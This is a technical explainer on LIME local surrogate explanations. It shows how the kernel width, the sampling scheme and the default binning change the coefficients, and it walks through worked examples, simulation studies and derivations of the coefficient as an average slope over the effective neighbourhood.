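# Choosing the neighbourhood in local surrogate explanations: kernel width, tuning by plausibility and confirmation bias

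## What is a local surrogate explanation, and what does the kernel width control?

Machine-learning models such as random forests and neural networks often predict well without showing users why a particular case got the answer it did. A local surrogate explanation covers one prediction at a time. The analyst picks a case (the instance), generates many other cases, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs, giving the most weight to cases near the instance. This simple model, usually a linear one, is the local surrogate. Its coefficients are the explanation and show, for example, how much of the prediction is associated with income and how much with debt.

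Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) popularised the approach in *Why Should I Trust You?* under the name LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the complex model's outputs, so it works for any classifier or regressor. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method's variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original by January 2025.

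The analyst still has to define "near", which in LIME mostly means choosing one number, the kernel width. This sets how quickly a case loses influence as its distance from the instance grows. Changing the width can change the explanation and sometimes reverse its sign.

### One case worked through

Suppose a bank has a model that predicts the probability that a loan applicant will default from four numeric features: debt, income, age and years in the present job. Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. The instance to be explained is an applicant whose debt is one standard deviation above average and whose other features are average. The model gives her a 0.60 probability of default. The numbers are invented, and the example uses only five sampled rows, rather than the 5,000 that LIME's library draws by default, so that a reader can check the arithmetic.

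| Row | Debt | Income | Age | Years in job | Model output | D² | Weight at width 0.5 | Weight at width 1.5 | Weight at width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
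| E | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.30 | 5 | under 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The method draws rows A to E at random, feeds them to the bank's model and records the outputs. It then computes each row's distance D from the instance, where D² is the sum of the squared differences between their feature values. The kernel turns this distance into a weight between 0 and 1. The library's default width for a table with four features is 1.5, so the weights that apply here are those in the second-to-last column.

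The analyst wants an explanation with only two features in it, which is what "sparse" means here. One way to choose them, and the library's own way for explanations of up to six features, is forward selection: add the feature that most improves the weighted fit, then the feature that most improves it given the first. Debt goes in first and income second. A weighted least-squares fit on those two gives

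predicted output ≈ 0.41 + 0.20 × debt − 0.13 × income.

Near this applicant, then, an extra standard deviation of debt goes with about 20 points more default risk, and an extra standard deviation of income with about 13 points less. The surrogate puts the applicant herself at 0.61, against the model's 0.60. (The library also adds a ridge penalty, a charge on large coefficients. It would shrink these two noticeably with six rows and hardly at all with 5,000 rows at the default width.)

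The other two weight columns use the same rows, model and outputs, but different kernel widths. At a width of 0.5, the five sampled rows have almost no weight, so the surrogate is fitted almost entirely to the instance. At a width of 5, every row counts nearly as much as the instance, so the surrogate is close to an ordinary regression on the whole sample.

### The objective and the kernel

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an instance $x$ as the solution of a minimisation problem:

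$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \bigl[\, \Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) \,\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the complex model, $G$ is the family of simple models under consideration (linear models, say) and $g$ is one member of it. The function $\pi_x$ gives each sampled point its proximity weight. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ under those weights, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The solution, $\xi(x)$, is the explanation. For the loss they use a weighted sum of squared errors,

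$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z$ is a sampled point in the form the complex model takes and $z'$ is the same point in the simplified form that the surrogate takes. In the bank example the two differ only in scale. Their penalty is a hard cap: $\Omega$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ features and zero otherwise. The chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning puts the practical upshot plainly: the software minimises only the loss, and the user picks $K$.

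The minimisation runs over $g$ alone. The weights $\pi_x$ enter as a given, so nothing in the objective favours one kernel width over another.

The Python library computes the weights as

$$\pi_x(z) = \sqrt{\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{\text{width}^2}\right)}$$

and, if the user supplies no width, sets it to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns in the training data. Both lines stand in the code of the tabular module, of which Hugging Face's *lime tabular* is a copy, and the documentation of LIME gives the same default. Taking the square root of the exponential is the same as halving the exponent, so the weight equals $\exp(-D^2 / (2\,\text{width}^2))$. A point one width away from the instance gets a weight of 0.61, a point two widths away gets 0.14, and a point three widths away gets 0.01.

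Not all authors write the kernel this way. Ribeiro and colleagues leave out the square root in the 2016 paper. Knab and colleagues also leave it out and present that version as the standard implementation, although the library's code includes the root. OptiLIME, a later procedure for choosing the width automatically, divides D² by the width itself, not by its square. The same curve of weights has a width of 1.5 in the library, 2.12 in the 2016 paper and 4.5 in OptiLIME, so a width quoted from a paper means little without its formula. Home-made code can differ further. One notebook on nbviewer omits the root when computing the distance and then squares the result again, so its weights depend on the fourth power of distance.

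### Where the samples come from

How local an explanation is depends on where the sampled points lie as well as how they are weighted. With numeric features and default settings, LIME's tabular code draws samples from the training data as a whole. If the user turns binning off, it draws each feature from a normal distribution centred on that feature's mean. The option `sample_around_instance`, which is off by default, moves the centre to the instance. Many descriptions of LIME are therefore wrong for tables. Knab and colleagues describe the samples as lying around the instance, and the library's introductory page, in the copy of the repository on uithub, reads "We sample instances around X".

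The mismatch probably goes back to the 2016 paper. Its sampling procedure switches off random parts of the instance, such as words, so the samples stay around that instance, but a table of numbers has no parts to switch off. The maintainers seem aware of this, since their list of wanted features includes better ways to sample around a point in tabular data.

Sampling from the centre of the data matters little for an average applicant, but if an applicant's debt is three standard deviations above the mean, only about seven of 5,000 sampled rows would have at least as much debt. The surrogate would then be fitted mostly to rows with less debt than hers. Molnar calls this sampling problematic, but he grants that such widely spread samples are more likely to include some with a different prediction, and the surrogate can't learn anything if all the predictions are the same. He also notes that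 the sampling ignores correlations between features, so some rows describe people who are unlikely to exist.

*LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter on how the weighting affects the surrogate, treats sampling and weighting as separate steps but mentions that they could be merged by sampling densely near the instance. LIME keeps them separate, so the surrogate depends on the sampling distribution multiplied by the kernel weights. This product is the effective neighbourhood, and the kernel width controls only the kernel weights.

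By default the library also bins every numeric feature, which changes what distance means. It cuts each column at the quartiles of the training data. To generate a new row, it draws one of the four bins for each feature, with probability proportional to the number of training rows in that bin, then picks a value inside the bin so the model has a complete row as input. The surrogate receives only a 1 for each feature whose bin matches the instance's and a 0 for every other feature. The code measures distance on these zeros and ones, so D² is the number of features that fall in a different bin from the instance's.

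With four features, there are only five possible distances, and at the default width their weights are 1, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. No row can get a weight below 0.41 at that width, however many features there are and however much the row differs from the instance. If debt follows a normal distribution, its top quarter begins about 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. Applicants at 0.7 and 3 then count as having the same debt as the woman in the example, while applicants at 0.6 and −3 count as differing from her in debt by the same amount. The option to sample around the instance has no effect while binning is on.

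Binning also changes the meaning of a coefficient from a slope to a comparison between rows inside the instance's bin and rows outside it. Garreau and von Luxburg point out in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that the coefficients then lose their obvious link with the model's gradient. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they ran LIME on one linear model with ten features, at one fixed example, first with four bins per feature and then with five. With five bins, all the coefficients dropped to nearly zero, both in their formula and in 100 repeated runs. A full description of the neighbourhood therefore includes the number of bins as well as the kernel width.

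### Text and images

LIME for text and images has the same problem in a milder form. The library deletes random words from a document, or divides an image into superpixels (patches of similar colour) and paints over a random selection of them. Each sample is an altered copy of the instance, so the sampling starts from the right place. Distance is also simpler, because it doesn't require combining features on different scales, such as age and debt. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) shows that a sample's weight depends only on the share of distinct words missing, and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows the same for patches. At the default width, a document that has lost half its distinct words gets a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths of them gets 0.02. Even a very large width does limited harm, because the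 coefficient of an image patch then tends to twice the difference between the model's average output with the patch visible and its average output over all samples, which still describes that one image. On an unbinned table, the same limit gives a linear summary of the whole dataset. However, Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width for text, and in one of their documents the word "came" has a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, on a scale where the default is 0.25.

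### Fidelity, stability and plausibility

People judge local surrogates by several standards, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the complex model's outputs in a stated neighbourhood. The library reports it as an R² weighted by the kernel weights, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. In the bank example it is 0.96. Changing the kernel width changes the weights, so scores at widths 0.5 and 5 measure fidelity over different neighbourhoods, and a fidelity figure is incomplete unless the neighbourhood is given with it.

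Stability is how little the explanation changes when the same procedure runs again with new random samples. Knab and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers small changes in the input or the underlying model. A perfectly stable procedure can still describe the model badly, since it may return the same poor fit every time.

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a person expects. An explanation in which debt raises the risk of default and income lowers it is highly plausible, because most loan officers would agree with it. Their agreement is evidence about lending, but we can only find out whether the bank's model works that way near this applicant by checking the model's outputs.

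Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an explanation that looked absurd but was correct. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data supported this explanation, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An analyst who had been adjusting the kernel width until the words looked sensible might well have rejected it.

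## How much does an explanation change when the kernel width changes?

In the bank example, the explanation hardly changes. Widening the kernel from 1.5 to 5 moves the debt coefficient from 0.20 to 0.19 and the income coefficient from −0.13 to −0.14. The change is small because the six model outputs lie close to a plane, which has the same slope everywhere. But few people need LIME to explain a model that is nearly linear, and the width matters much more when the model curves.

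### One feature, where the right answer is visible

Philipp Kopper ran the most detailed tests of this for *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter that Molnar supervised. The simplest test has two features, one that affects the target roughly as a sine curve and one that is pure noise. Kopper trained a random forest whose predictions followed the curve closely except at the edges, where data were sparse. Since only one feature matters, plotting the predictions against it shows whether they rise or fall at a given point.

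At the instance that Kopper chose, the curve slopes steeply downward. With a kernel width of 0.08, LIME gave a slope of −4.5, which matches the curve. With a width of 2, the slope averaged +0.64 over repeated runs. A user with the narrow kernel would conclude that raising the feature lowers the prediction a lot, whereas the wide kernel would suggest a slight increase. At widths of 0.05 and 0.1, the surrogates followed the curve at the instance. At 0.25 and 0.3 they lay between the local slope and the overall trend, and from 0.5 upwards they were close to the overall trend. A second instance, where the curve slopes upward, showed the same progression.

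The default widths work badly here because the surrogate would describe the dataset rather than the instance. *LIME and Neighborhood* gives the R package's default as the square root of the number of features, or 1.41 for two features, and the Python library's formula gives 1.06.

One figure in Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* shows three surrogates fitted to the prediction for a feature value of 1.6, with only the kernel width changed. Molnar asks whether the feature's effect there is negative, positive or absent. He chose the example to show that changing the width can reverse the effect's sign, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. A small step away from 1.6 and a large one can move the prediction in opposite directions, so a negative and a positive answer can both be true of the model.

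With one feature, a reader can look at the curve and doesn't need the surrogate. Molnar expects the problem to get worse with many features, and there is then no single curve to look at.

### Simulations where the true slopes are known

To test LIME with more features, Kopper generated data from formulas, so the true slopes were known for comparison. The features were normally distributed and moderately correlated.

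The control was a linear formula with slopes of 4, −3 and 5, and the model to be explained was an ordinary linear regression. Once the kernel was no longer tiny, its width hardly mattered, and the estimated slopes stayed close to the true ones even for very large kernels.

At tiny widths LIME failed even on this model. A likely cause is that almost all the weights are near zero, so a penalty on large coefficients, like the one in the Python library, can outweigh the little data that remains. Kopper had expected LIME to fit noise at these widths, but the outputs of a linear regression lie exactly on a plane, so they contain no noise.

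In the next formula, the first feature has a slope of 5 until it reaches a value of 5 and a slope of 0 after that, so its average slope over the whole range is 2.5. This time Kopper explained a MARS model, a type of regression that joins straight segments and can reproduce the kink at 5 exactly. A random forest gave the same pattern, but less clearly. Kopper compared LIME's coefficients with the true local slopes at four instances, two on each side of the kink.

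Only widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the true slope, and the upper limit differed from instance to instance. For three features, the default widths of 1.30 in Python and 1.73 in R are again too wide. Kopper also refitted the surrogate 100 times at each width, with new random samples, to measure how much the coefficients varied. Below 0.1, they varied so much that a user could learn almost nothing from a single run.

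At kernel widths above 0.7, the coefficients were steady but drifted towards the average slope of 2.5. That is half the true effect for an instance on the sloping side, while the true effect on the flat side is zero. Running LIME again would reveal the instability of a narrow kernel, but it wouldn't expose either of these errors because a wide kernel gives similar coefficients each time.

In a third formula, the slope for one feature is −4 when the feature is below 4, 3 between 4 and 6, and −3 above 6. The pattern was the same, but a smaller range of widths recovered the local slope. This is expected, since the neighbourhood has to fit within one segment and still contain enough samples for a stable fit. It is also a problem for users, because the models that most need explaining have the narrowest range of suitable widths.

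Using a distance measure that needs no kernel width does not necessarily make the explanation local. As of July 2019, the R package applied no kernel to Gower's distance, which combines numeric and categorical columns. Kopper tried this distance on the data with two kinks and got the global trend instead of the local slope. *LIME Pitfalls*, a set of lecture slides from Interpretable Machine Learning, attributes this to points far from the instance keeping a weight above zero. Without a kernel width to adjust, the neighbourhood was fixed at a size that was too large.

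Kopper switched binning off for these tests and advises others to do the same. With binning on, distances take only a few values, so the ranges above don't apply to users who keep the library's defaults.

Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, kept the bins and reached a similar result. They drew three features at random between −1 and 1 and set the outcome to 1 only when the first two were both above −1/3. If the second feature is below −1/3, the outcome is 0 regardless of the first feature's value, so the first should have no importance there. They trained a random forest on 400 such rows and ran LIME in R with 10 bins and otherwise default settings.

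LIME gave the first feature much the same importance whether or not it could affect the outcome. Where it could not, its scores should have been zero, but their absolute values averaged 0.41 over 50 repetitions of the simulation, on a scale where the largest score is 1. Bladen and colleagues then varied the number of bins and the kernel width, doubling the width at each step from 0.2 to 3.2 times the median distance between rows. Narrower kernels more clearly separated the region where the feature could affect the outcome from the region where it could not. Fewer bins made the scores slightly less noisy.

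They show this comparison as plots, without an error value for each width, so it supports the direction of Kopper's result but can't confirm its size. Their paper also proposes a rival measure designed to give zero in such regions. That would matter when judging which method is better, but it doesn't affect a comparison of LIME at different widths.

### Real data

With real data nobody knows the true local effects, so these tests can only show whether explanations agree with one another.

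Kopper trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle hires in Washington, D.C. from features such as temperature, wind speed and season. Each LIME explanation could contain only three features. For a range of kernel widths from just above 0 to 20, Kopper computed several explanations of the same day and recorded the share that included each feature. If repeated runs agree, every feature's share is close to 0 or 1.

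Ideally, the runs would disagree at very small widths, agree on a local answer over a range of larger widths, and then change gradually to the global answer. Only some days came close to this pattern.

| Day | Top three in a stable local range | Top three at large widths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature, wind speed, weather situation (widths 0.5 to 1) | Temperature, humidity, wind speed |
| 3 | Temperature, wind speed, season | Temperature, humidity, season |
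| 4 and 8 | Some agreement, much less convincing | Temperature, humidity, season |
| 2 and 6 | None | Temperature, humidity, season |

On day 1, widening the kernel removes the weather situation from the explanation and adds humidity. On days 2 and 6, the explanations differ between runs until the kernel is so wide that every run gives the global answer. Kopper's simulations had suggested using the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable. On those two days, a user who followed this rule would get a global model labelled as a local one.

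The stable local explanations may be less local than they look, since Kopper noticed that they were similar across many days. According to the chapter, much of this is due to LIME sampling from the whole dataset, which Laugel and colleagues had already criticised after a test on data shaped like two half-moons.

The bicycle study also has limits. Kopper judged the stable ranges by eye from plots, and the feature count ignores signs and sizes, so an effect could reverse without changing the count. Even the global answer varies by day, with wind speed third on day 1 and season third on the other days, probably because the forest relies on them about equally.

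Amoukou and Brunel (2026) found in *Regional Explanations* that halving the kernel width changed the sign of 20% of LIME coefficients. They trained a random forest on 80% of the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 rows and 20 features, and ran LIME on the other 200 rows. The larger width was the median distance between pairs of rows, a common rule of thumb for kernels.

Halving the width is more than the slight change Amoukou and Brunel describe. In the Python library, reducing the width from the median distance to half of it cuts the weight of a row at the median distance from 0.61 to 0.14. Yet two careful analysts could easily choose these two widths. For 20 standardised, uncorrelated features, the median distance between two rows is a little over 6, so half of it is close to the library's default of 3.35.

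The 20% probably overstates the effect of kernel width alone. A sign change in a coefficient near zero matters little, but it counts toward the 20% as much as a sign change in a large one. Some signs also change between runs at the same width because the random samples differ. The appendix that describes the test doesn't report how many, so we can't tell how many of the reversals came from changing the width.

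### Errors that a better width does not remove

Some errors in LIME explanations have little to do with the kernel width. Amoukou and Brunel also built a model whose output is either 2 times one feature or 5 times another, depending on the sign of a third. Two other features never affect the output, but LIME still gave both non-zero scores. All the features were independent, so sampling noise is the likely cause. The width affects how much noise there is, but someone reading a single explanation can't distinguish that noise from a small real effect.

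A surrogate can also fail to match the prediction it is supposed to explain. Interpretable Machine Learning gives an example from credit data, where a random forest predicted a probability of 0.143 for one applicant. A linear surrogate with three features predicted 0.283, nearly twice as high. A surrogate with all nine features, each allowed to have a curved effect, predicted 0.148. The three-feature surrogate was wrong because it was too simple, but the nine-feature one is much harder to read.

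Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, tested whether such misses matter and whether they disappear as the neighbourhood shrinks. They trained neural networks on 16 public datasets, after converting every feature into binary columns. They compared LIME with two methods of their own, which also fit linear surrogates with five coefficients but require the surrogate's output to equal the model's at the instance. They call such a surrogate anchored. Every method received the same samples.

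They score each surrogate mainly by its relevance error. To compute it, take all the cases for which the surrogate gives the same output as it gives for the instance, and measure how far the model's outputs for those cases are from its output for the instance. For a surrogate with coefficients $w$ and an instance $x$,

$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(f(z) - f(x)\bigr)^2 \;\Big|\; w \cdot z = w \cdot x\Bigr]$$

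where $f$ is the network, with outputs between −1 and 1, and $z$ is a random case from the neighbourhood. If the error is low, cases that are equivalent according to the explanation really do get similar predictions.

Koriche and colleagues controlled locality by drawing each sample with probability proportional to $e^{-\sigma h}$, where $h$ is the number of columns in which it differs from the instance. At $\sigma = 0$ every combination of values is equally likely, and at $\sigma = 1.75$ a sample differs from the instance in about one column in seven.

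They left LIME's kernel width at its default and varied $\sigma$ instead. For columns with two values, changing $\sigma$ has the same effect as changing the width. If D² counts the columns that differ, weighting evenly spread samples with the library's kernel gives the same effective neighbourhood as setting $\sigma = 1/(2\,\text{width}^2)$. Their range of $\sigma$ therefore matches kernels from infinitely wide down to a width of about 0.53.

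They ran this sweep on four of the datasets, with 5,000 samples and ten instances each. At every value of $\sigma$, LIME's relevance error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the anchored surrogates. Shrinking the neighbourhood cut the error on three datasets, by a factor of about three on one and 1.7 on the other two, but it helped all the methods, not just LIME.

The exception was COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, where the error did not fall steadily. The network itself misclassified about 40% of COMPAS cases, so there may have been little local structure to find.

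Even when fitted to 100,000 samples, LIME had a higher relevance error on all four datasets than anchored surrogates fitted to 100.

The anchoring condition is the most plausible reason. A separate comparison at $\sigma = 1$ covered ten instances from each of the 16 datasets, and LIME's surrogate missed the network's prediction in all 160 cases. The average miss per dataset ranged from 0.03 to 0.78, on a scale from −1 to 1.

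An analyst looking only at local fidelity wouldn't notice that LIME's surrogate misses the model's prediction at the instance. On COMPAS, LIME had a lower fidelity error than the best anchored surrogate (0.094 against 0.104), because a surrogate that doesn't have to match that prediction can fit the rest of the neighbourhood better. Across the 160 cases, LIME's fidelity advantage correlated strongly with the size of its miss (0.92).

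The exact ratios are only a rough guide, partly because Koriche and colleagues designed their methods to keep relevance error low, whereas LIME minimises a different quantity. Results also vary a lot between instances. On the Adult dataset at $\sigma = 1$, LIME's relevance error was $0.136 \pm 0.159$, against $0.094 \pm 0.095$ for the better of the anchored methods, and a difference of that size over ten instances could be due to chance. The consistency across datasets is stronger evidence, since LIME had the higher relevance error on 15 of the 16 and tied on the other.

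A narrow enough kernel forces the surrogate to match the model's prediction at the instance, as a width of 0.5 nearly does in the bank example, but it leaves almost no data for estimating the slopes. Across the neighbourhoods in the sweep, narrowing the neighbourhood did not make LIME perform as well as the anchored surrogates. An analyst comparing explanations at several widths should therefore also compare the surrogate's output at the instance with the model's prediction. This check doesn't require knowing the true effects, and it reveals a mismatch that a high fidelity score can hide.

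## What does the mathematics say about the effect of the kernel width?

With binning switched off and enough samples, LIME's coefficient for each feature equals the average slope of the complex model in that feature over the effective neighbourhood. Changing the kernel width changes which slopes go into the average. The coefficients have a different meaning with the library's default bins, and at very small widths there are too few samples for either interpretation to hold.

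### From kernel width to average slope

Take one numeric feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the training data. Let $x$ be the instance's value and $w$ the kernel width. With binning off, the library draws values from a normal distribution with the data's mean and spread, then weights each value $a$ by the kernel. The effective neighbourhood is therefore proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-x)^2}{2w^2}\right).$$

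Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve. Its centre $m$ and variance $s^2$, which *Explaining the Explainer* also uses, are

$$m = \frac{w^2\mu + \sigma^2 x}{w^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{w^2\sigma^2}{w^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The centre lies between the data mean and the instance, close to the instance when the kernel is narrow and close to the data mean when it is wide. With several features, the same formulas apply to each one separately, because the library draws the features independently and the weight is a product of one factor per feature.

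Fitting a weighted regression to samples from the whole dataset gives the same coefficients as fitting an unweighted regression to samples from the effective neighbourhood, as long as the number of samples is unlimited. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, prove this equivalence. In an unweighted regression on independent features, the coefficient of feature $j$ is its covariance with the model's output divided by its variance:

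$$\beta_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a_j, f(a))}{s^2}.$$

The last step is Stein's lemma, an identity for normal distributions. If $\varphi$ is the density of the effective neighbourhood, its derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $-(a_j - m_j)\varphi/s^2$. Integration by parts then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\right] = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\,\varphi\,da = -\int f\,\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial a_j}\,da = \frac{1}{s^2}\int (a_j-m_j)\,f\,\varphi\,da = \beta_j.$$

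In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove this for a variant of LIME that samples from a normal distribution around the instance and uses no kernel. They note that it gives the same result as SmoothGrad, a method for neural networks that averages the gradient over nearby points. In their tests on three datasets, the two methods gave nearly the same explanations with about 100 or more samples. Replacing their sampling distribution with the effective neighbourhood extends the proof to LIME with its kernel.

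The derivation assumes many samples, no ridge penalty and no bins. The data need not be normal or uncorrelated, because the library samples numeric columns as if they were.

For a linear model, the average slope is the same at every width. For a model made of straight segments, the average weights each segment's slope by the share of the effective neighbourhood that lies on it. Suppose the slope is 5 below a kink and 0 above it, and the neighbourhood's centre is one unit below the kink. With an effective standard deviation of 0.5, about 98% of the neighbourhood is below the kink and the coefficient is 4.9. With a standard deviation of 2, the share is 69% and the coefficient is 3.5. Kopper's simulations showed the same shift in the coefficient as the neighbourhood widened.

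Limiting the explanation to a few features doesn't change this. The features are independent in the effective neighbourhood, so dropping one leaves the coefficients of the others unchanged.

### How local is the default width?

The formulas for $m$ and $s^2$ show how much of the dataset the default width covers. The figures below are calculated from those formulas and are not published measurements. They assume features standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

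| Number of features | Default width | Standard deviation of the effective neighbourhood | How far its centre lies from the data mean towards the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 31% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.92 | 15% |
| 20 | 3.35 | 0.96 | 8% |
| 50 | 5.30 | 0.98 | 3% |

With ten features and the default kernel width, the effective neighbourhood is almost as wide as the dataset, and its centre is much closer to the average case than to the instance. For an applicant whose debt is three standard deviations above the mean, the neighbourhood is centred only 0.45 standard deviations above the mean. The default width grows with the number of features, so adding features makes every explanation less local.

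*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also concludes that the default width isn't truly local, because it exceeds 1 for two or more features. This argument is weaker, since a width of 1.06 with two features still puts the centre nearly halfway to the instance.

The centre of the weighted samples can distort the surrogate as much as their spread. Suppose a model with ten features outputs the square of one of them, and the instance has a value of 2 for that feature, where the true slope is 4. At the default width the centre is at 0.30, so LIME's coefficient is 0.60. The surrogate also predicts 1.97 for the instance, where the model gives 4. If the user turns on `sample_around_instance`, the centre moves to 2 and the coefficient becomes 4 at every width, because the slopes on either side of the instance average to exactly 4. For this model, then, the width affects the coefficient only when the samples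 are not centred on the instance.

An off-centre neighbourhood also makes different instances look alike. With ten features, two applicants whose debt differs by two standard deviations have neighbourhoods whose centres differ by only 0.3.

### A slope that changes sign

The kernel width can still have an effect when the neighbourhood is centred on the instance. For example, a model with one feature might have the output $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$, with the instance at $x = 0$. The curve falls between −1 and 1 and rises outside that interval. Its slope at the instance is −3.

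Suppose the data have a mean of 0 and are spread so widely that the effective standard deviation $s$ is practically the same as the kernel width. The average slope over the neighbourhood is

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}[3a^2 - 3] = 3s^2 - 3,$$

and the share of the model's variation that the line accounts for is

$$R^2 = \frac{3(s^2-1)^2}{3(s^2-1)^2 + 2s^4}.$$

The table, again the author's arithmetic, applies these formulas to four widths. The typical error is the root mean square difference between the line and the curve, $\sqrt{6}\,s^3$.

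| Effective standard deviation | LIME's slope | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 0.93 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 0.32 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.46 | 19.6 |

At a standard deviation of 1, the feature has no effect according to the explanation, although moving from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 2. At a standard deviation of 2, the feature seems to have a strong positive effect. This is partly right, since moving from 0 to 2 raises the output by 2, but the feature has the opposite effect close to the instance.

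As the neighbourhood grows, R² drops to zero and then recovers, approaching 0.6 for very large neighbourhoods, while the typical error keeps rising. R² recovers because it measures the error relative to the total variation in the model's outputs, which also grows. An analyst who chose among widths of 1, 1.5 and 2 by the best R² would pick 2, where both the slope and the typical error are largest. OptiLIME and any other procedure that uses R² to choose a width must account for this recovery.

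### Models made of steps

Random forests and other tree models have flat outputs with sudden jumps, so their slope is zero almost everywhere. The average-slope formula would give a coefficient of zero, which is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues state Stein's lemma for functions whose derivative exists almost everywhere, but the integration by parts also requires that the function has no jumps. The covariance formula still holds, and for one feature it gives

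$$\beta = \sum_k J_k\,\varphi(t_k),$$

where $J_k$ is the height of the jump at the point $t_k$, and $\varphi$ is the density of the effective neighbourhood. Each jump counts according to how densely the neighbourhood covers it.

Suppose a forest's output rises by 0.2 at a point 0.3 away from the centre of the neighbourhood and is flat everywhere else. The coefficient is 0.009 when the effective standard deviation is 0.1, 0.16 when it is 0.3, and 0.08 when it is 1. The coefficient peaks when the standard deviation equals the distance to the jump, so the width largely determines which jumps the explanation reflects. With many jumps of both signs, the coefficient can rise and fall repeatedly as the kernel widens.

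At a small enough width, the neighbourhood contains no jumps in the forest's prediction. *s-LIME* (2022) notes that the surrogate then has zero slope, which is correct for the model but useless to the reader. It suggests using a larger width or explaining the prediction with rules. The true slope at the instance therefore isn't a sensible target for a forest, and the analyst has to decide how large a change in the feature the explanation should cover.

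### What the default bins change

Most of this doesn't apply to users who keep the library's default bins. With bins, $D^2$ is just $h$, the number of the $d$ features whose bin differs from the instance's. At the default width, $w^2 = 0.5625\,d$, so the weight is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{h}{2w^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{h}{d}\right).$$

When every feature differs, $h = d$ and the weight is 0.41. The floor of 0.41 in the bank example therefore holds for any number of features, and all weights lie between 0.41 and 1. (*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which would make the floor 0.51, but the code on Hugging Face has the version used here.)

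In practice the range is even narrower. With quartile bins, a sampled row differs from the instance in about three quarters of its features, which gives it a weight of about 0.51. For ten features, the kernel raises the weighted share of rows that match the instance on a given feature from 25% to only 26.7%. The kernel therefore has very little effect at its default width, and most of the locality comes from the bins.

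Garreau and von Luxburg have analysed LIME with bins twice, and their results appear to conflict over whether the width can make a feature disappear. In *Explaining the Explainer*, they give the surrogate binned features but let the kernel measure distance on the raw values, which is not how the library does it. They prove that, for a linear model, each coefficient is proportional to the model's partial derivative. Their formula contains two integrals over the instance's bin, but it simplifies to

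$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \times \bigl(\text{mean of feature } j \text{ inside the instance's bin} - \text{mean outside it}\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the model's slope and both means are taken over the effective neighbourhood. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the factor in brackets depends on the width and can be zero or negative.

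A feature's surrogate coefficient is zero when the centre of the effective neighbourhood falls in the middle of the instance's bin. As the kernel widens, the centre moves from the instance towards the data mean. If the middle of the bin lies between those two points, one kernel width makes the coefficient zero.

For example, suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution, the model is linear with slope 1, and the instance has a value of 0.5, in the quartile bin from 0 to 0.67. The coefficient is 0.43 at a very large width, 0.13 at a width of 1, zero at 0.69 and −0.27 at 0.3. It turns negative even though the model is increasing throughout. This happens because, at small widths, most of the rows outside the bin are above it, so moving out of the bin usually means a higher value.

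Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the cancellation on a model that outputs ten times one feature minus ten times another and ignores eight more. At a width of 1, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model's weights for the two features are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero and the first was not. An analyst who saw only that explanation would conclude that the model doesn't use the second feature.

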